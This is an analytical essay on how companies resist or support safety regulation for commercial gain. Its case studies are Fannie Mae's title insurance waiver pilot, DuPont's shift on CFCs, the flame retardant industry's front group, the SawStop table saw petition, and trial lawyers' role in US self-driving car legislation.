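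The free credit freeze still competes with the bureaus' paid products. *Credit Freezes* (Fintech Takes, 2024) describes an attempt to freeze a report on Experian's website after a large data breach that year. The site first offered a "lock", which did much the same thing as part of a $24.99-a-month subscription. The free freeze was several menus further in. It is hard to say how much fraud the 2018 law has prevented. A freeze does nothing to stop a thief using an existing credit card, and it protects only people who place it at all three bureaus, so a confusing menu could leave a good many people exposed.

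### Title insurance and the automated check

A homeowner who refinances a mortgage usually has to buy the new lender a title insurance policy, which pays out if someone else turns out to have an earlier claim on the property, such as an unpaid debt secured on it. The policy covers the lender, not the homeowner, according to the Federal Housing Finance Agency's (FHFA) *Director Sandra Thompson's Statement on Title Acceptance Pilot* (2024). FHFA regulates Fannie Mae, a government-controlled company that buys mortgages from lenders.

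The Federal Housing Finance Agency's (FHFA) pilot let Fannie Mae buy certain refinanced loans without title insurance if an automated review found little risk. The first provider, Doma, used a machine-learning system to assess the title. FHFA chose refinancing because the borrower keeps the same house, which leaves fewer chances for a new title problem to arise. The Structured Finance Association's *Biden Administration Reopens Fannie Mae Program to Waive Title Insurance Requirement* (2024) put the possible saving at $1,500 on a $300,000 mortgage.

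The software picks out the loans least likely to need insurance but, unlike a phone lock, doesn't make the harm rarer. The insurers' trade group, the American Land Title Association (ALTA), is therefore right that the pilot shifts risk instead of removing it. The important question is how much risk Fannie Mae is left with, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Title Acceptance Pilot at Fannie Ready for Takeoff* (Hollier, 2025) cites an estimate that expanding the pilot could save consumers up to $96 million a year without significantly increasing the risk of title defects.

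The insurers' best counterargument comes from a study by the actuarial firm Milliman, which the association of state insurance regulators lists for discussion at ALTA's suggestion (NAIC, 2026). The study attributes 40% of refinance costs to fraud and forgery claims, which are seven times as expensive as typical title claims. A search of public records can easily miss a forged signature. But 40% of a small cost is still small, and the figure doesn't show how often a refinanced loan leads to such a claim.

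The insurers stopped the first version of the pilot before it started. Members of Congress questioned FHFA's director about it at a hearing in May 2023, and by August, according to ALTA, FHFA and Fannie Mae had confirmed dropping it. ALTA also says that 90% of title companies are small businesses, the kind of firm that Olson expected to need an association.

President Biden revived the pilot in March 2024. Seventeen members of Congress demanded on 18 November that FHFA halt it "until proven beneficial for homebuyers". The pilot started the next day, according to Fannie Mae's *Pilot Transparency*. In December, after the country's largest mortgage lender joined the pilot, ALTA asked FHFA to wait for the Trump administration.

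The new administration expanded the pilot. Inman's *Trump administration expands Fannie Mae title waiver program* (2025) reports that FHFA's new director, Bill Pulte, added a second provider, Westcor, in July 2025. Westcor is itself a title insurer, and title insurance still backed its product. In the formula's terms, Westcor had a substitute to sell, so it had less reason to fight. ALTA's chief executive responded more mildly, but the association continued to oppose the pilot. In August 2026, the chief economist of First American, a large title insurer, called the pilot the first step towards a more volatile mortgage market (Flemming, *Skipping title insurance in a mortgage refinance isn't worth the risk*, 2026).

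On 22 October 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to make the pilot permanent. The pilot had covered selected refinances in some markets, for loans below 80% of the home's value. Sexton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order targeting mortgage insurance and refinancing costs*, reports that the order directs FHFA to raise that ceiling, admit more providers and drop the geographic limits. Lenders, who stand to make more loans if refinancing gets cheaper, welcomed the order.

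The order doesn't make these changes by itself. EconoTimes' *White House orders mortgage changes aimed at lowering housing costs* (2026) notes that several of the order's measures depend on regulatory approval and legal requirements. Fannie Mae still lists the pilot as active, with an end date of 30 November 2027. Few borrowers can benefit for now, because the 30-year mortgage rate reached 7.32% in the week of the order and hardly anyone refinances at that rate (O'Donnell, 2026, *Trump Signs Executive Order Aimed at Taming Housing Costs*). With so few loans, it may take years to learn whether skipping the policy leads to more losses.

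### Four ways to hold up a device

The firms in these episodes used four main tactics. A dash means that the episode offers no clear example.

| Tactic | Phone kill switch | Credit freeze | Title pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to carry the device | Carriers declined Samsung's free software | — | — |
| Warning of a new hazard | Hackers could disable phones | — | Lenders and taxpayers could bear uninsured losses |
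| Offering a weaker alternative | A database that covered few countries | Monitoring that reports fraud afterwards | — |
| Asking for delay | — | — | Halt until proven, then wait for a new president |

Refusing a device is the cheapest way to block it, but this works only if the company controls how the device reaches customers. Carriers had that control over Samsung's phones but not over Apple's software. Fannie Mae decides which loans it will buy, so title insurers never had that control and went to Congress and the regulator instead.

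A firm's warning is less convincing if the alternative it prefers carries the same danger. CTIA feared that hackers would hijack a kill switch, yet it encouraged customers to use apps that lock and wipe a phone remotely, which hackers might also hijack. The title insurers' warning is more convincing, since a policy can cover a forgery that the software misses. Antivirus makers also warned of new dangers when Microsoft restricted their access to Windows.

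A firm that offers a weaker alternative can say it is already dealing with the problem. The phone database and credit monitoring were both of some use, but thieves kept their main opportunities, which were selling stolen phones abroad and opening fraudulent accounts.

Requests for delay are hard to argue with when they sound like requests for evidence. The members of Congress wanted proof that the title pilot helped homebuyers, but FHFA meant to run the pilot to find that out. A sincere request for more evidence would have proposed a smaller trial or a better way to measure losses. Fannie Mae started the pilot about 15 months after FHFA dropped it. At the full scale assumed in the $96 million estimate, borrowers would have saved up to $120 million in that time. The actual pilot was far smaller, so the insurers probably protected only a fraction of that amount, but they also kept the idea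 from spreading for more than a year.

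## When have companies backed safety rules, and what did they gain?

A safety rule can increase a firm's income as well as reduce it. Westcor, the title insurer that joined Fannie Mae's pilot, had a product to sell in the scheme, which its trade association opposed. Other firms have lobbied to introduce or keep mandates because they sold a substitute, sold the remedy that the rule would in practice require, or held the patents on that remedy. American car insurers campaigned for air bags because they paid for crash injuries.

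### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned circuit boards. DuPont sold them as Freon and had more than half of American production capacity in the mid-1970s (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Chlorine is a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

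DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, and argued that governments should wait for that research. It lost sales anyway, because companies gave up CFC aerosols and the United States banned them in 1978. This left the industry with too many factories, and DuPont struggled to raise its prices. It had begun looking for replacements, spending $15m in the late 1970s according to *How the world waited too long to rescue the shield* (Linden, 1993), or about $70m according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). The replacements cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were legal, and DuPont almost stopped the research after 1980.

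British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1986 DuPont backed a treaty limiting worldwide emissions, and said substitutes could be on sale in volume in roughly five years if companies had the necessary incentives. The treaty, the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, called for CFC production to fall by half before the end of the century.

DuPont did not yet want to go further. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts in CFCs. *Du Pont*, a case study hostile to the company, quotes the letter. Later that month the Ozone Trends Panel, an international scientific review, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3%. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

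### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont said it acted because of the science, and one of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. The timing supports this account, since the company's patents and research programme were the same on 24 March as on 4 March, and only the evidence had changed. The pledge also went beyond what the law required. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first called for a complete phase-out that September, six months after DuPont's announcement.

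Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had already made its choice in 1986, when the cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute. The two main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with fewer competitors able to make them. Buyers would probably accept the price, because the refrigerant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. The substitutes needed only a law to remove the cheaper CFCs from the market. In the formula, a rule would raise N, the profit from the substitute, from almost nothing to a large sum, while the profit at risk from CFCs was modest. Joseph Glas, who ran DuPont's Freon division, saw "tremendous market potential" in the prospect of regulation.

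Patents explain less of the industry's support for the CFC treaty than some critics suppose. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN's environment programme, said the industry backed the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs and new compounds would be more profitable. But DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that expiring patents had not influenced them. The new patents mostly came afterwards, and in 1986 DuPont could at most hope for them. ACHR News' *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants* reports that the company's researchers had filed 20 patents for one family of refrigerants by the end of 1989.

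The prospect of selling substitutes does not by itself explain why DuPont backed limits on CFCs. Britain's ICI and France's Atochem also had the money and expertise to make substitutes, yet they resisted strict limits. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, recalls that the American negotiators he led came across an official European instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. But DuPont had already lost its aerosol sales, while the Europeans had kept theirs. It also faced the threat of strict American rules that, unlike a treaty, would not bind its foreign rivals.

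DuPont was probably willing to accept limits in 1986 because of the substitutes and the threat of domestic rules, and probably chose when to give up CFCs altogether because of the 1988 findings. The company had also influenced what scientists believed. Forecasts of ozone loss depended on how fast CFC use would grow, and Linden reports that DuPont's representatives kept telling scientists the market was "mature" while output was rising by roughly 7% a year. Robert Watson, an atmospheric scientist who had believed them, later accused them of lying. DuPont said it did not know until 1986 that the market would grow.

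### What DuPont gained

Some of the early profit came from CFCs themselves, because production limits make a chemical scarce and raise its price. In August 1988 The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported an EPA projection that the five American producers would gain about $7 billion from the treaty and the resulting shortages. An analyst quoted in the article said DuPont's CFC profits were already 50% higher in 1987 than in 1986. DuPont said it would spend most of the money on research into alternatives.

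DuPont did not keep all the gains it might have expected. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall and restricted HCFCs, transitional substitutes that do less damage to ozone and that DuPont had planned to sell in large quantities. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning rather than wait for DuPont's new solvent. This undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Owning a substitute was also risky, since one promising solvent turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*.

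DuPont continued to resist the rule's details after backing it. In January 1990 the company testified that bringing the phase-out forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site that collects failed industry predictions. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) shows that the company chose 1996 as its own deadline the following year.

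The public gained a great deal. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits the Montreal Protocol with ending 99% of the world's production of these chemicals. But some of the replacements are potent greenhouse gases, as Maxwell and Briscoe pointed out in 1997.

### Flame retardants and California's furniture standard

From 1975, California required the foam inside upholstered furniture to withstand a small open flame for 12 seconds. The standard, Technical Bulletin 117, did not specify any chemical, but manufacturers usually met it by adding flame retardants to the foam. Many of them sold the same furniture in other states, so California's test created demand for flame retardants across the country.

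Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL Industrial Products controlled 40% of the world market for flame retardants, according to EDF's *The truth will out*, which cites the Chicago Tribune. Olson expected concentrated groups like this to organise easily. In 2007 the industry set up Citizens for Fire Safety, which described itself as a coalition of firefighters, burn centres, doctors and community activists. The three manufacturers helped create the group, chose its leaders and funded it, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Chemical Firms Reviewing Flame Retardant Advocacy Efforts*.

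The group fought state bills that would have restricted the chemicals. The Los Angeles Times' *Exposed* (2015) quotes its former head as saying it "killed 58 of 60 bills" in five years. He may have exaggerated his success, but he had less reason to invent his other admission, that he did not believe the industry had the science to show its products were safe and effective.

David Heimbach, a burn doctor and one of the group's best-known witnesses, testified in 2011 against a California bill that could have reduced the use of the chemicals. Center for Public Integrity's *American Chemistry Council lied about lobbying role on flame retardants, consultant says* reports that his testimony was false and that Citizens for Fire Safety paid him $240,000 in 2010 and 2011.

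The evidence that the standard saved lives is weak. Fire deaths fell across the United States in these decades as people smoked less and installed smoke alarms, so a fall in California would not show that its foam rule had worked. The test also differed from real fires. It put a small flame directly on bare foam, but in a real fire the fabric usually catches first, and the fire is much larger than the test flame by the time it reaches the foam. The test also used an open flame, although smouldering cigarettes caused more furniture fires than candles or matches.

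The manufacturers' best evidence was a set of government tests from 1988, in which furnishings treated with flame retardants gave people far more time to escape. But those furnishings contained much more of the chemicals than an ordinary sofa did. The tests showed that enough retardant can slow a fire, but they didn't show that California's standard required enough.

The chemicals are a health concern because they escape from the foam into household dust, which people swallow or inhale. The chemist Arlene Blum, quoted in *Chicago Tribune Investigation Reveals Deceptive Chemical Industry Tactics*, from Californians for Toxic Free Fire Safety, compared them to banned pesticides such as DDT and said they end up in people, pets and wildlife. She was campaigning against the chemicals, but independent studies have linked one widely used family, the PBDEs, to hormone disruption and to lower IQ scores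 in children exposed before birth. Studies of this kind cannot rule out every other cause, but the case against the chemicals does not require that certainty if their benefit is close to zero.

The Tribune exposed the campaign in May 2012, and Citizens for Fire Safety closed soon afterwards. In 2013 California replaced the open-flame test with one in which a smouldering cigarette must not set the upholstery alight. The change didn't ban flame retardants, but it ended the rule that had driven their sales, because manufacturers can pass the new test with a suitable fabric and no retardant in the foam. Chemtura sued to stop the change and lost, and in 2021 the new test became the national standard.

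### SawStop and the table saw

A table saw's spinning blade sticks up through a flat surface, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. American emergency departments treated about 26,500 injuries from contact with these blades in 2017, including 2,800 amputations. These estimates come from *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates household products.

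Stephen Gass, a physicist and patent attorney, invented a brake that puts an electrical signal on the blade. Touching the blade changes the signal, and the brake then stops the blade within milliseconds and drops it below the table. Gass first tried to license the brake to established manufacturers and began making saws only after years of rejection, according to a post in *Government REVERSES SawStop Decision*, a woodworkers' forum thread and so a weak source. He wanted a royalty of up to 8% of a saw's wholesale price, which the manufacturers thought excessive.

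In April 2003 Gass and his colleagues at SawStop petitioned CPSC to require such a system on table saws. CPSC proposed a rule in 2017 and a revised version in 2023. Under the proposed rule, the blade could cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into a probe representing a finger when the probe moved into the spinning blade at one metre per second. A cut that shallow misses the nerves and arteries and heals easily.

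The saw makers resisted because of the cost of complying and of paying a competitor, not because they earned money from severed fingers. Their objections on cost had merit. CPSC itself estimated that the cheapest saws would more than double in price, to $400 or more, and that a typical small saw would cost $285 to $700 more. Their trade group, the Power Tool Institute, also said that the test gave unreliable results, and Bosch warned that the safety system might fail without a properly grounded outlet. CPSC tested four saws and found that the results were repeatable and that disconnecting the ground made no difference.

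A rough calculation shows why buyers and regulators might disagree. At the 2017 rate of about 38 emergency visits a year for every 10,000 saws, a saw kept for ten years has a 3.8% chance of sending somebody to hospital. If the brake prevents 90% of the harm, as CPSC assumed, paying $285 to $700 for it is worthwhile when the average injury costs more than about $8,000 to $20,000. Figures from the National Consumers League, cited in Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*, imply a cost to society of about $73,000 per injury. But a hobbyist who expects to be careful will put his own risk far below 3.8% and buy the cheaper saw. About 66 of the 437 public comments on the 2017 proposal supported regulation. Many of the opponents were woodworkers who wanted to choose for themselves, and some owned a SawStop.

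The strongest objection concerned SawStop's patents, which the company used to keep a competitor off the market while asking the government to require this kind of safety technology. That gave people reason to doubt its motives. In 2015, while CPSC was still considering its petition, SawStop asked another federal agency to block imports of a Bosch saw that retracted its blade with a small explosive charge. The agency did so in January 2017, after finding that Bosch had infringed two SawStop patents. CPSC had tested both saws and found that SawStop's cut the probe by 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres and Bosch's by 1.8 to 2.5, so American buyers lost access to a saw that worked about as well.

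This objection had weakened by the time of the revised proposal. Two of the patents had expired, the German owner of the Festool brand had bought SawStop, and other manufacturers were selling systems that worked differently. In February 2024 SawStop agreed to share one remaining key patent if CPSC adopted the rule, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. The objection still had some force, because the rival systems were sold on expensive sliding saws, while small bench saws made up 79% of sales, and SawStop's offer did not cover its other patents.

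CPSC formally withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025, and any future attempt would have to start with a new proposed rule (Federal Register, 2025). In January 2026, CPSC listed the withdrawal among its achievements, saying it had prevented "a would-be table saw monopoly" and describing the proposal as a mandate for a single patented technology (CPSC, 2026). But the 2023 text had said that the rule "does not dictate how" manufacturers must comply. The single-technology description was closer to the truth in 2017, when Bosch's saw had just been excluded, than in 2025.

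For more than twenty years, SawStop sought a rule requiring safety brakes on table saws, but it never got one. Its commercial success came from selling saws to people who wanted the brake and from patents that kept a competitor out.

### A result to reach or a product to buy

Economists usually prefer rules that set a result to rules that prescribe a product, because firms can then look for the cheapest way to comply. All three of these rules were worded to set a result. California's standard named no chemical, and CPSC's proposal named no brake. So a rule's wording is a poor guide to whether its supporters have a product to sell. It is more useful to ask how many ways there are to comply and whether the required result is closely tied to the harm.

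The Montreal Protocol directly limited the chemicals that destroyed ozone, and a company could comply by buying DuPont's substitute, recycling its old refrigerant or washing circuit boards with water. CPSC's table saw test also tracked the harm closely, since a shallow cut in the probe means a shallow cut in a finger, but patents limited the ways to comply. California's flammability test tracked the harm poorly and left most furniture makers with one practical way to comply, so the firms that supplied it could profit whether or not anyone was safer.

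A rule can require patented technology, but the price of using the patents should be settled before the vote. A regulator could require a binding offer to license every patent needed to comply at a stated royalty, or delay the rule until the patents expire. SawStop made its offer more than twenty years after its petition, and Congress had to recover part of the CFC producers' windfall after the treaty was signed. A law that required AI developers to buy audits would raise the same problem if only a few firms could supply them.

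It also matters whether anyone checks the outcome and can change the rule. The Montreal Protocol set up independent expert panels to review the evidence periodically, and governments tightened the limits as the evidence grew worse, including limits on substitutes that DuPont wanted to sell. CPSC tracked table saw injuries. It estimated about 30,100 in 2010, when the industry's voluntary standard began to require better blade guards, and 30,000 in 2021, so the manufacturers could not plausibly claim that the guards had solved the problem. California tested whether foam passed an open-flame test but did not check whether fewer people died, and the test stayed in place for 38 years.

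## Who opposes self-driving cars, and how much of it is about income from crashes?

Software that drives more safely than people would cost American injury lawyers, body shops, parts sellers and car insurers some of their income from crashes. Critics of the lawyers think this helps explain why Congress has tried and failed since 2017 to pass a national law on self-driving cars. Drivers' unions and independent truckers also object, but drivers would lose work even if the cars crashed as often as people do. Whether any of these groups is hindering safety depends first on how safe the cars are.

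### How much safer are the cars?

Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because it voluntarily reports how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. Its competitors must report their crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

The most careful independent comparison is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. Until 2025, federal rules required companies to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people don't report about half of their crashes to the police. IIHS therefore took companies' reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and cases in which the automation was off, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. It counted a crash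 that set off an airbag, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of the crashes met the standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no driver.

Waymo's own published comparison now covers more than 220 million miles. The economist Alex Tabarrok cites it in Marginal Revolution's *Trial Lawyers Lobby Against Autonomous Vehicles* and concedes that it is not fully independent. A third study, by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, counted insurance claims instead of crash reports. Jeff Farrah, who runs the self-driving industry's trade association, presented the study's main result to the Senate in *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026).

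| Source | Driverless miles | What it counted | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | About 50 million | Crashes a person would report to the police | 68% fewer |
| IIHS | About 50 million | Injury crashes | 81% fewer |
| Waymo | Over 220 million | Serious injuries | 94% fewer |
| Waymo | Over 220 million | Airbag deployments | 82% fewer |
| Swiss Re | 3.8 million | Property damage claims | 76% fewer |

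The IIHS result depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people would report, but only large errors in that judgement would reverse it. If they had wrongly excluded as many driverless Waymo crashes as they counted, Waymo's rate would still be about 36% below the human rate. The advantage also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo had 4% more.

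These studies provide little evidence about deaths. More than 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, over roughly 3.3 trillion miles of driving, so average drivers would cause only two or three deaths in 220 million miles. The studies also cover only one company's cars in a handful of cities, and no heavy trucks.

Crash counts also leave out some harms. Maxwell (2026) reports in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* that Waymo's cars have delayed emergency crews, worsened traffic jams and driven through construction zones. A fire chief who complains about a robotaxi blocking a fire engine is not protecting income from crashes.

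### The quiet repair trade

Boyd and LKQ both warn investors about such technology, but so far robotaxis have cost body shops and parts sellers almost nothing. At the human crash rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced about 200 crashes serious enough to report, roughly 136 more than its cars had in four years. Human drivers had nearly 900,000 such crashes in the same places. Even over 220 million miles, Waymo's cars would avoid only about 600 crashes at the same rates.

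Robotaxis therefore can't explain the 2 to 4% fall in repairable claims that Boyd estimated for the end of 2025. Automatic braking may explain some of it, but claims can also fall when drivers crash as often as before and don't file. IIHS notes that many drivers don't report crashes to the police, partly to avoid higher premiums, and those drivers have even more reason not to tell their insurer. Body shops still get the work if these drivers pay for repairs themselves, but lose it if the damage goes unrepaired, even though driving is no safer. A fall in claims is therefore a poor measure of how much income body shops have lost to safety technology.

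The repair trade has put its effort into getting access to vehicle data and repair tools rather than into opposing self-driving cars. On 10 February 2026, a House subcommittee considered twelve car-safety bills, including one on self-driving cars. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* quotes the Auto Care Association, which represents the independent parts and repair business, praising the subcommittee for the REPAIR Act. That bill, which would guarantee independent shops that access, passed by voice vote.

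This makes sense for a trade made up of many small firms, since the loss they face is distant. A shop that can't get data from a car's computers loses the job today, however many crashes there are. Driverless cars also carry expensive sensors that minor impacts can damage, so shops that can do the work should earn more from each remaining repair.

### The lawyers and the 2018 bill

The House passed the first SELF DRIVE Act unanimously in 2017. Through preemption, in which national law overrides state law, it would have barred states and cities from placing "unreasonable restrictions" on self-driving cars. Safe Home Alabama's *House Passes Major Piece of Driverless Vehicle Legislation* explains that sponsors had left out commercial trucks to win support from both parties. A Senate committee unanimously approved a companion bill, AV START, but it never reached the Senate floor.

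The lawyers' national association, the American Association for Justice (AAJ), was concerned that preemption might override the state laws under which injured people sue, and that companies might force passengers into arbitration. Companies do this with a terms-of-service clause that sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

Senate staff changed the bill over months of negotiation, partly to win the lawyers over, and circulated a new draft in December 2018. On the Monday, AAJ said it could support the section on state-law claims and forced arbitration, because it preserved those claims and made forced arbitration less likely for people whom a self-driving car injured or killed. By Friday, having read the whole draft, AAJ opposed the bill. It said that other new sections would harm the rights of consumers, passengers and road users, according to Courtney's *Driverless Cars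 Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support*. Senator John Thune, a sponsor, had called the lawyers a "big part of the equation" for getting Democrats to sign on.

Thune's remark is good evidence that the lawyers had influence, but they weren't the only obstacle. Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* traces the opposition to a group of Democratic senators led by Dianne Feinstein, who wrote publicly in March 2018 about preemption, cybersecurity and consumer protection. Cycling and pedestrian groups wanted more protection for people outside the car. Democrats and their allies attacked the new draft in the days between AAJ's two messages, which must have made it harder for the lawyers to stand by even partial support. Three of the senators still opposed the bill, and Congress then became absorbed in a dispute over border wall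 funding.

### Accountability or income?

Tabarrok accuses trial lawyers of lobbying against self-driving cars for nearly a decade because they earn so much from ordinary accidents. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blames "the industry that profits when people get injured or killed in car accidents".

Lawyers earn money from crashes, but how much is hard to measure. Tabarrok puts annual payouts from American car insurers for liability and medical costs at $180–220 billion. Lawyers receive only part of this, since many people settle without one. If lawyers handled a quarter of a $200 billion total and kept a third of what they won, they would earn about $17 billion a year. If every car matched Waymo's 81% lower rate of injury crashes, they would lose about $14 billion of that, and would need to earn more than five times as much per remaining case to make up for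 it.

Some cases involving self-driving cars would be worth more to lawyers. Waymo insures each vehicle for $5 million, according to Tabarrok, far more than most human drivers carry, and a large company stands behind the car. These cases are the closest thing lawyers have to a replacement for the income they would lose from fewer crashes, and forced arbitration and broad preemption would take many of them away. So when AAJ asks Congress to preserve the right to sue, it is protecting both injured people and its members' fees, and we can't tell from the request alone which matters more to it.

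The lawyers' other conduct suggests they may not want to keep self-driving cars off the road. In 2026 Daniel Hinkle, a lawyer for AAJ, testified on behalf of its Maryland counterpart against a state bill to allow fully self-driving cars. He said the objection was "not to the deployment of automated vehicle technology" (Hinkle 2026, *Testimony SB 909 / HB 1295*). He asked for a named company that would be legally responsible for each car, a ban on forced arbitration, and state approval before a company could operate. He also recommended as a model a Virginia bill that would allow the cars, which a group trying to keep them off the road would have little reason to do.

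One of Hinkle's points is strong regardless of who makes it. The Maryland bill would have dealt with a defect by suspending the affected car's registration. If the fault is in the software, every other car in the fleet would still be driving with the same fault. Hinkle compares this to impounding a reckless motorist's car and letting him drive another the next day.

Other evidence favours the critics. In July 2026 AAJ opposed a federal rule change that would let self-driving cars operate without manual brakes, an issue that has little to do with the right to sue. AAJ's chief executive, Linda Lipsen, reported this in Lipsen (2026), *From driverless cars to pesticide immunity*, an article for other lawyers in which she accused corporations of seeking laws "to end lawyers' practices and limit Americans' rights". She was describing a range of bills, and a trade association can be expected to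 defend its members' business, but she mentioned lawyers' practices before Americans' rights.

The American Association for Justice's objection in June to a proposal that would reduce crash reporting is easier to defend. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by insurers that pay for crashes, also found that the current reporting system can't support continuous monitoring if self-driving cars become widespread.

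On balance, the lawyers have acted more like people bargaining over who pays for crashes than like people trying to keep crashes frequent. They may have delayed a national law, but they have not stopped self-driving cars, because companies have expanded in states that allow them. A national law would matter most in states that do not allow the cars.

### What the 2026 bill would change

Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, circulated a new SELF DRIVE Act in January 2026. It would override full and partial state bans on self-driving cars if the manufacturer had prepared a "safety case", a documented argument that its vehicle is safe. It would also let companies build cars without steering wheels. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* reports that the January draft would have lifted restrictions on driverless trucks.

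Public Citizen, the Center for Auto Safety and other consumer and road-safety groups objected to the draft in *Disregard for consumer safety, state and local law, and civil justice* (2026), a letter to the subcommittee. Under the draft, the manufacturer would keep the safety case private, and federal regulators could see it only by subpoena during an investigation. The draft also defined the software as the driver. The groups wanted the law to name the manufacturer instead, because nobody can ticket software or suspend its licence.

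The letter made the same two arguments about lawsuits as AAJ. The groups wrote that Waymo uses forced arbitration and that Uber, its partner in some cities, has long defended the practice. The draft did not prohibit it. Arbitration mainly affects passengers, since a pedestrian who never signed up for the service hasn't agreed to it, but preemption could affect anybody the car hits. The draft contained a clause meant to save state lawsuits from preemption, but the groups thought it too ambiguous to rely on.

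The groups had most of the better arguments. If a document written by a manufacturer can override state law, someone other than the manufacturer should read it. Their complaint that the draft required no federal safety standards was probably out of date within weeks, because the bill had been changed by February to establish some, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026).

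The companies also had reasonable arguments, since fifty different sets of rules make it expensive to run a taxi or freight service across state lines. But the engineer Philip Koopman, a critic of the industry, told TribLive that its trade association seeks the most permissive law it can get in each state and so helped create the patchwork. The association disputed that description and said it supports state and federal policies that encourage safe deployment.

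Firms that expect to be sued have as much at stake in liability law as the lawyers who expect to sue them. Uber and Lyft lobbied Congress to include immunity from some lawsuits in its next transport spending bill (Short 2026, *Uber and Lyft Want Congress to Let Them Off the Hook*). In New York, Uber spent nearly $9.6 million advertising Governor Kathy Hochul's proposals to limit payouts for car-crash injuries, including a $100,000 cap on some awards for pain and suffering. Its fight with the state's trial lawyers held up the budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber's Lobbying Battle Against Trial Lawyers Snarls NY Budget* (2026). That dispute was about car crashes in general, with or without a human driver.

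### Paying the victim first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 offers a way to settle much of the argument over liability. Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist. Under American product liability law, the cyclist may have to work out whether the carmaker, the software developer or the fleet operator was at fault, then prove that the product was defective. Under the British rule, as Marginal Revolution describes it:

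1. One insurer covers the vehicle, whether a person or the software is driving.
2. The insurer pays the cyclist directly, and the cyclist doesn't have to prove a defect.
3. If the software was at fault, the insurer recovers the money from the manufacturer.

The cyclist is paid sooner, and the argument about the software is between two companies that regularly deal with each other. Tabarrok thinks insurance would also encourage safety better than lawsuits do. A fleet produces enough data for an insurer to price its risk precisely, while juries reach verdicts late and unpredictably.

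This would answer Hinkle's complaint that a victim might not know whom to hold responsible. It would also remove much of the lawyers' work of proving fault, though victims would still hire them to argue about how bad the injuries were.

Tabarrok's case for insurance as a safety device depends on what injured people can win, because insurers set premiums according to what they expect to pay. If Congress restricted injury claims or let companies send them to arbitration, payouts and premiums would fall, and manufacturers would have less reason to be careful. Lawsuits can also bring out documents that a company would rather keep private, as they did with DuPont's pollution, whereas an insurer and a manufacturer may settle quietly. The British rule works best if victims keep strong rights against the insurer, so the lawyers' demands and Tabarrok's proposal are more compatible than he suggests.

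Parliament passed the Act before any robotaxi service operated in Britain, so its drafters had no claims to learn from. Neither the Maryland testimony nor the consumer groups' letter discusses such a rule. An offer to put one into an American bill would be a good test of whether the lawyers care mainly about compensation, because a group that does should welcome it.

### Jobs in New York, Washington and on the highway

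Unions resisted the 2026 SELF DRIVE Act, according to Bloomberg Government. Their members are paid to drive, and crashes are a danger of the job. Because the unions' interest doesn't depend on how safe the software is, better safety evidence is unlikely to change their minds.

In January 2026 Governor Hochul proposed letting robotaxi companies apply to run commercial services in New York State outside New York City. She withdrew the plan on 19 February (Bloomberg Government, *New York's Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion*, 2026). Her office said the decision followed conversations with stakeholders, including in the legislature. Taxi and rideshare drivers had an obvious reason to oppose the plan, but her office's explanation doesn't show whose objection led her to withdraw it.

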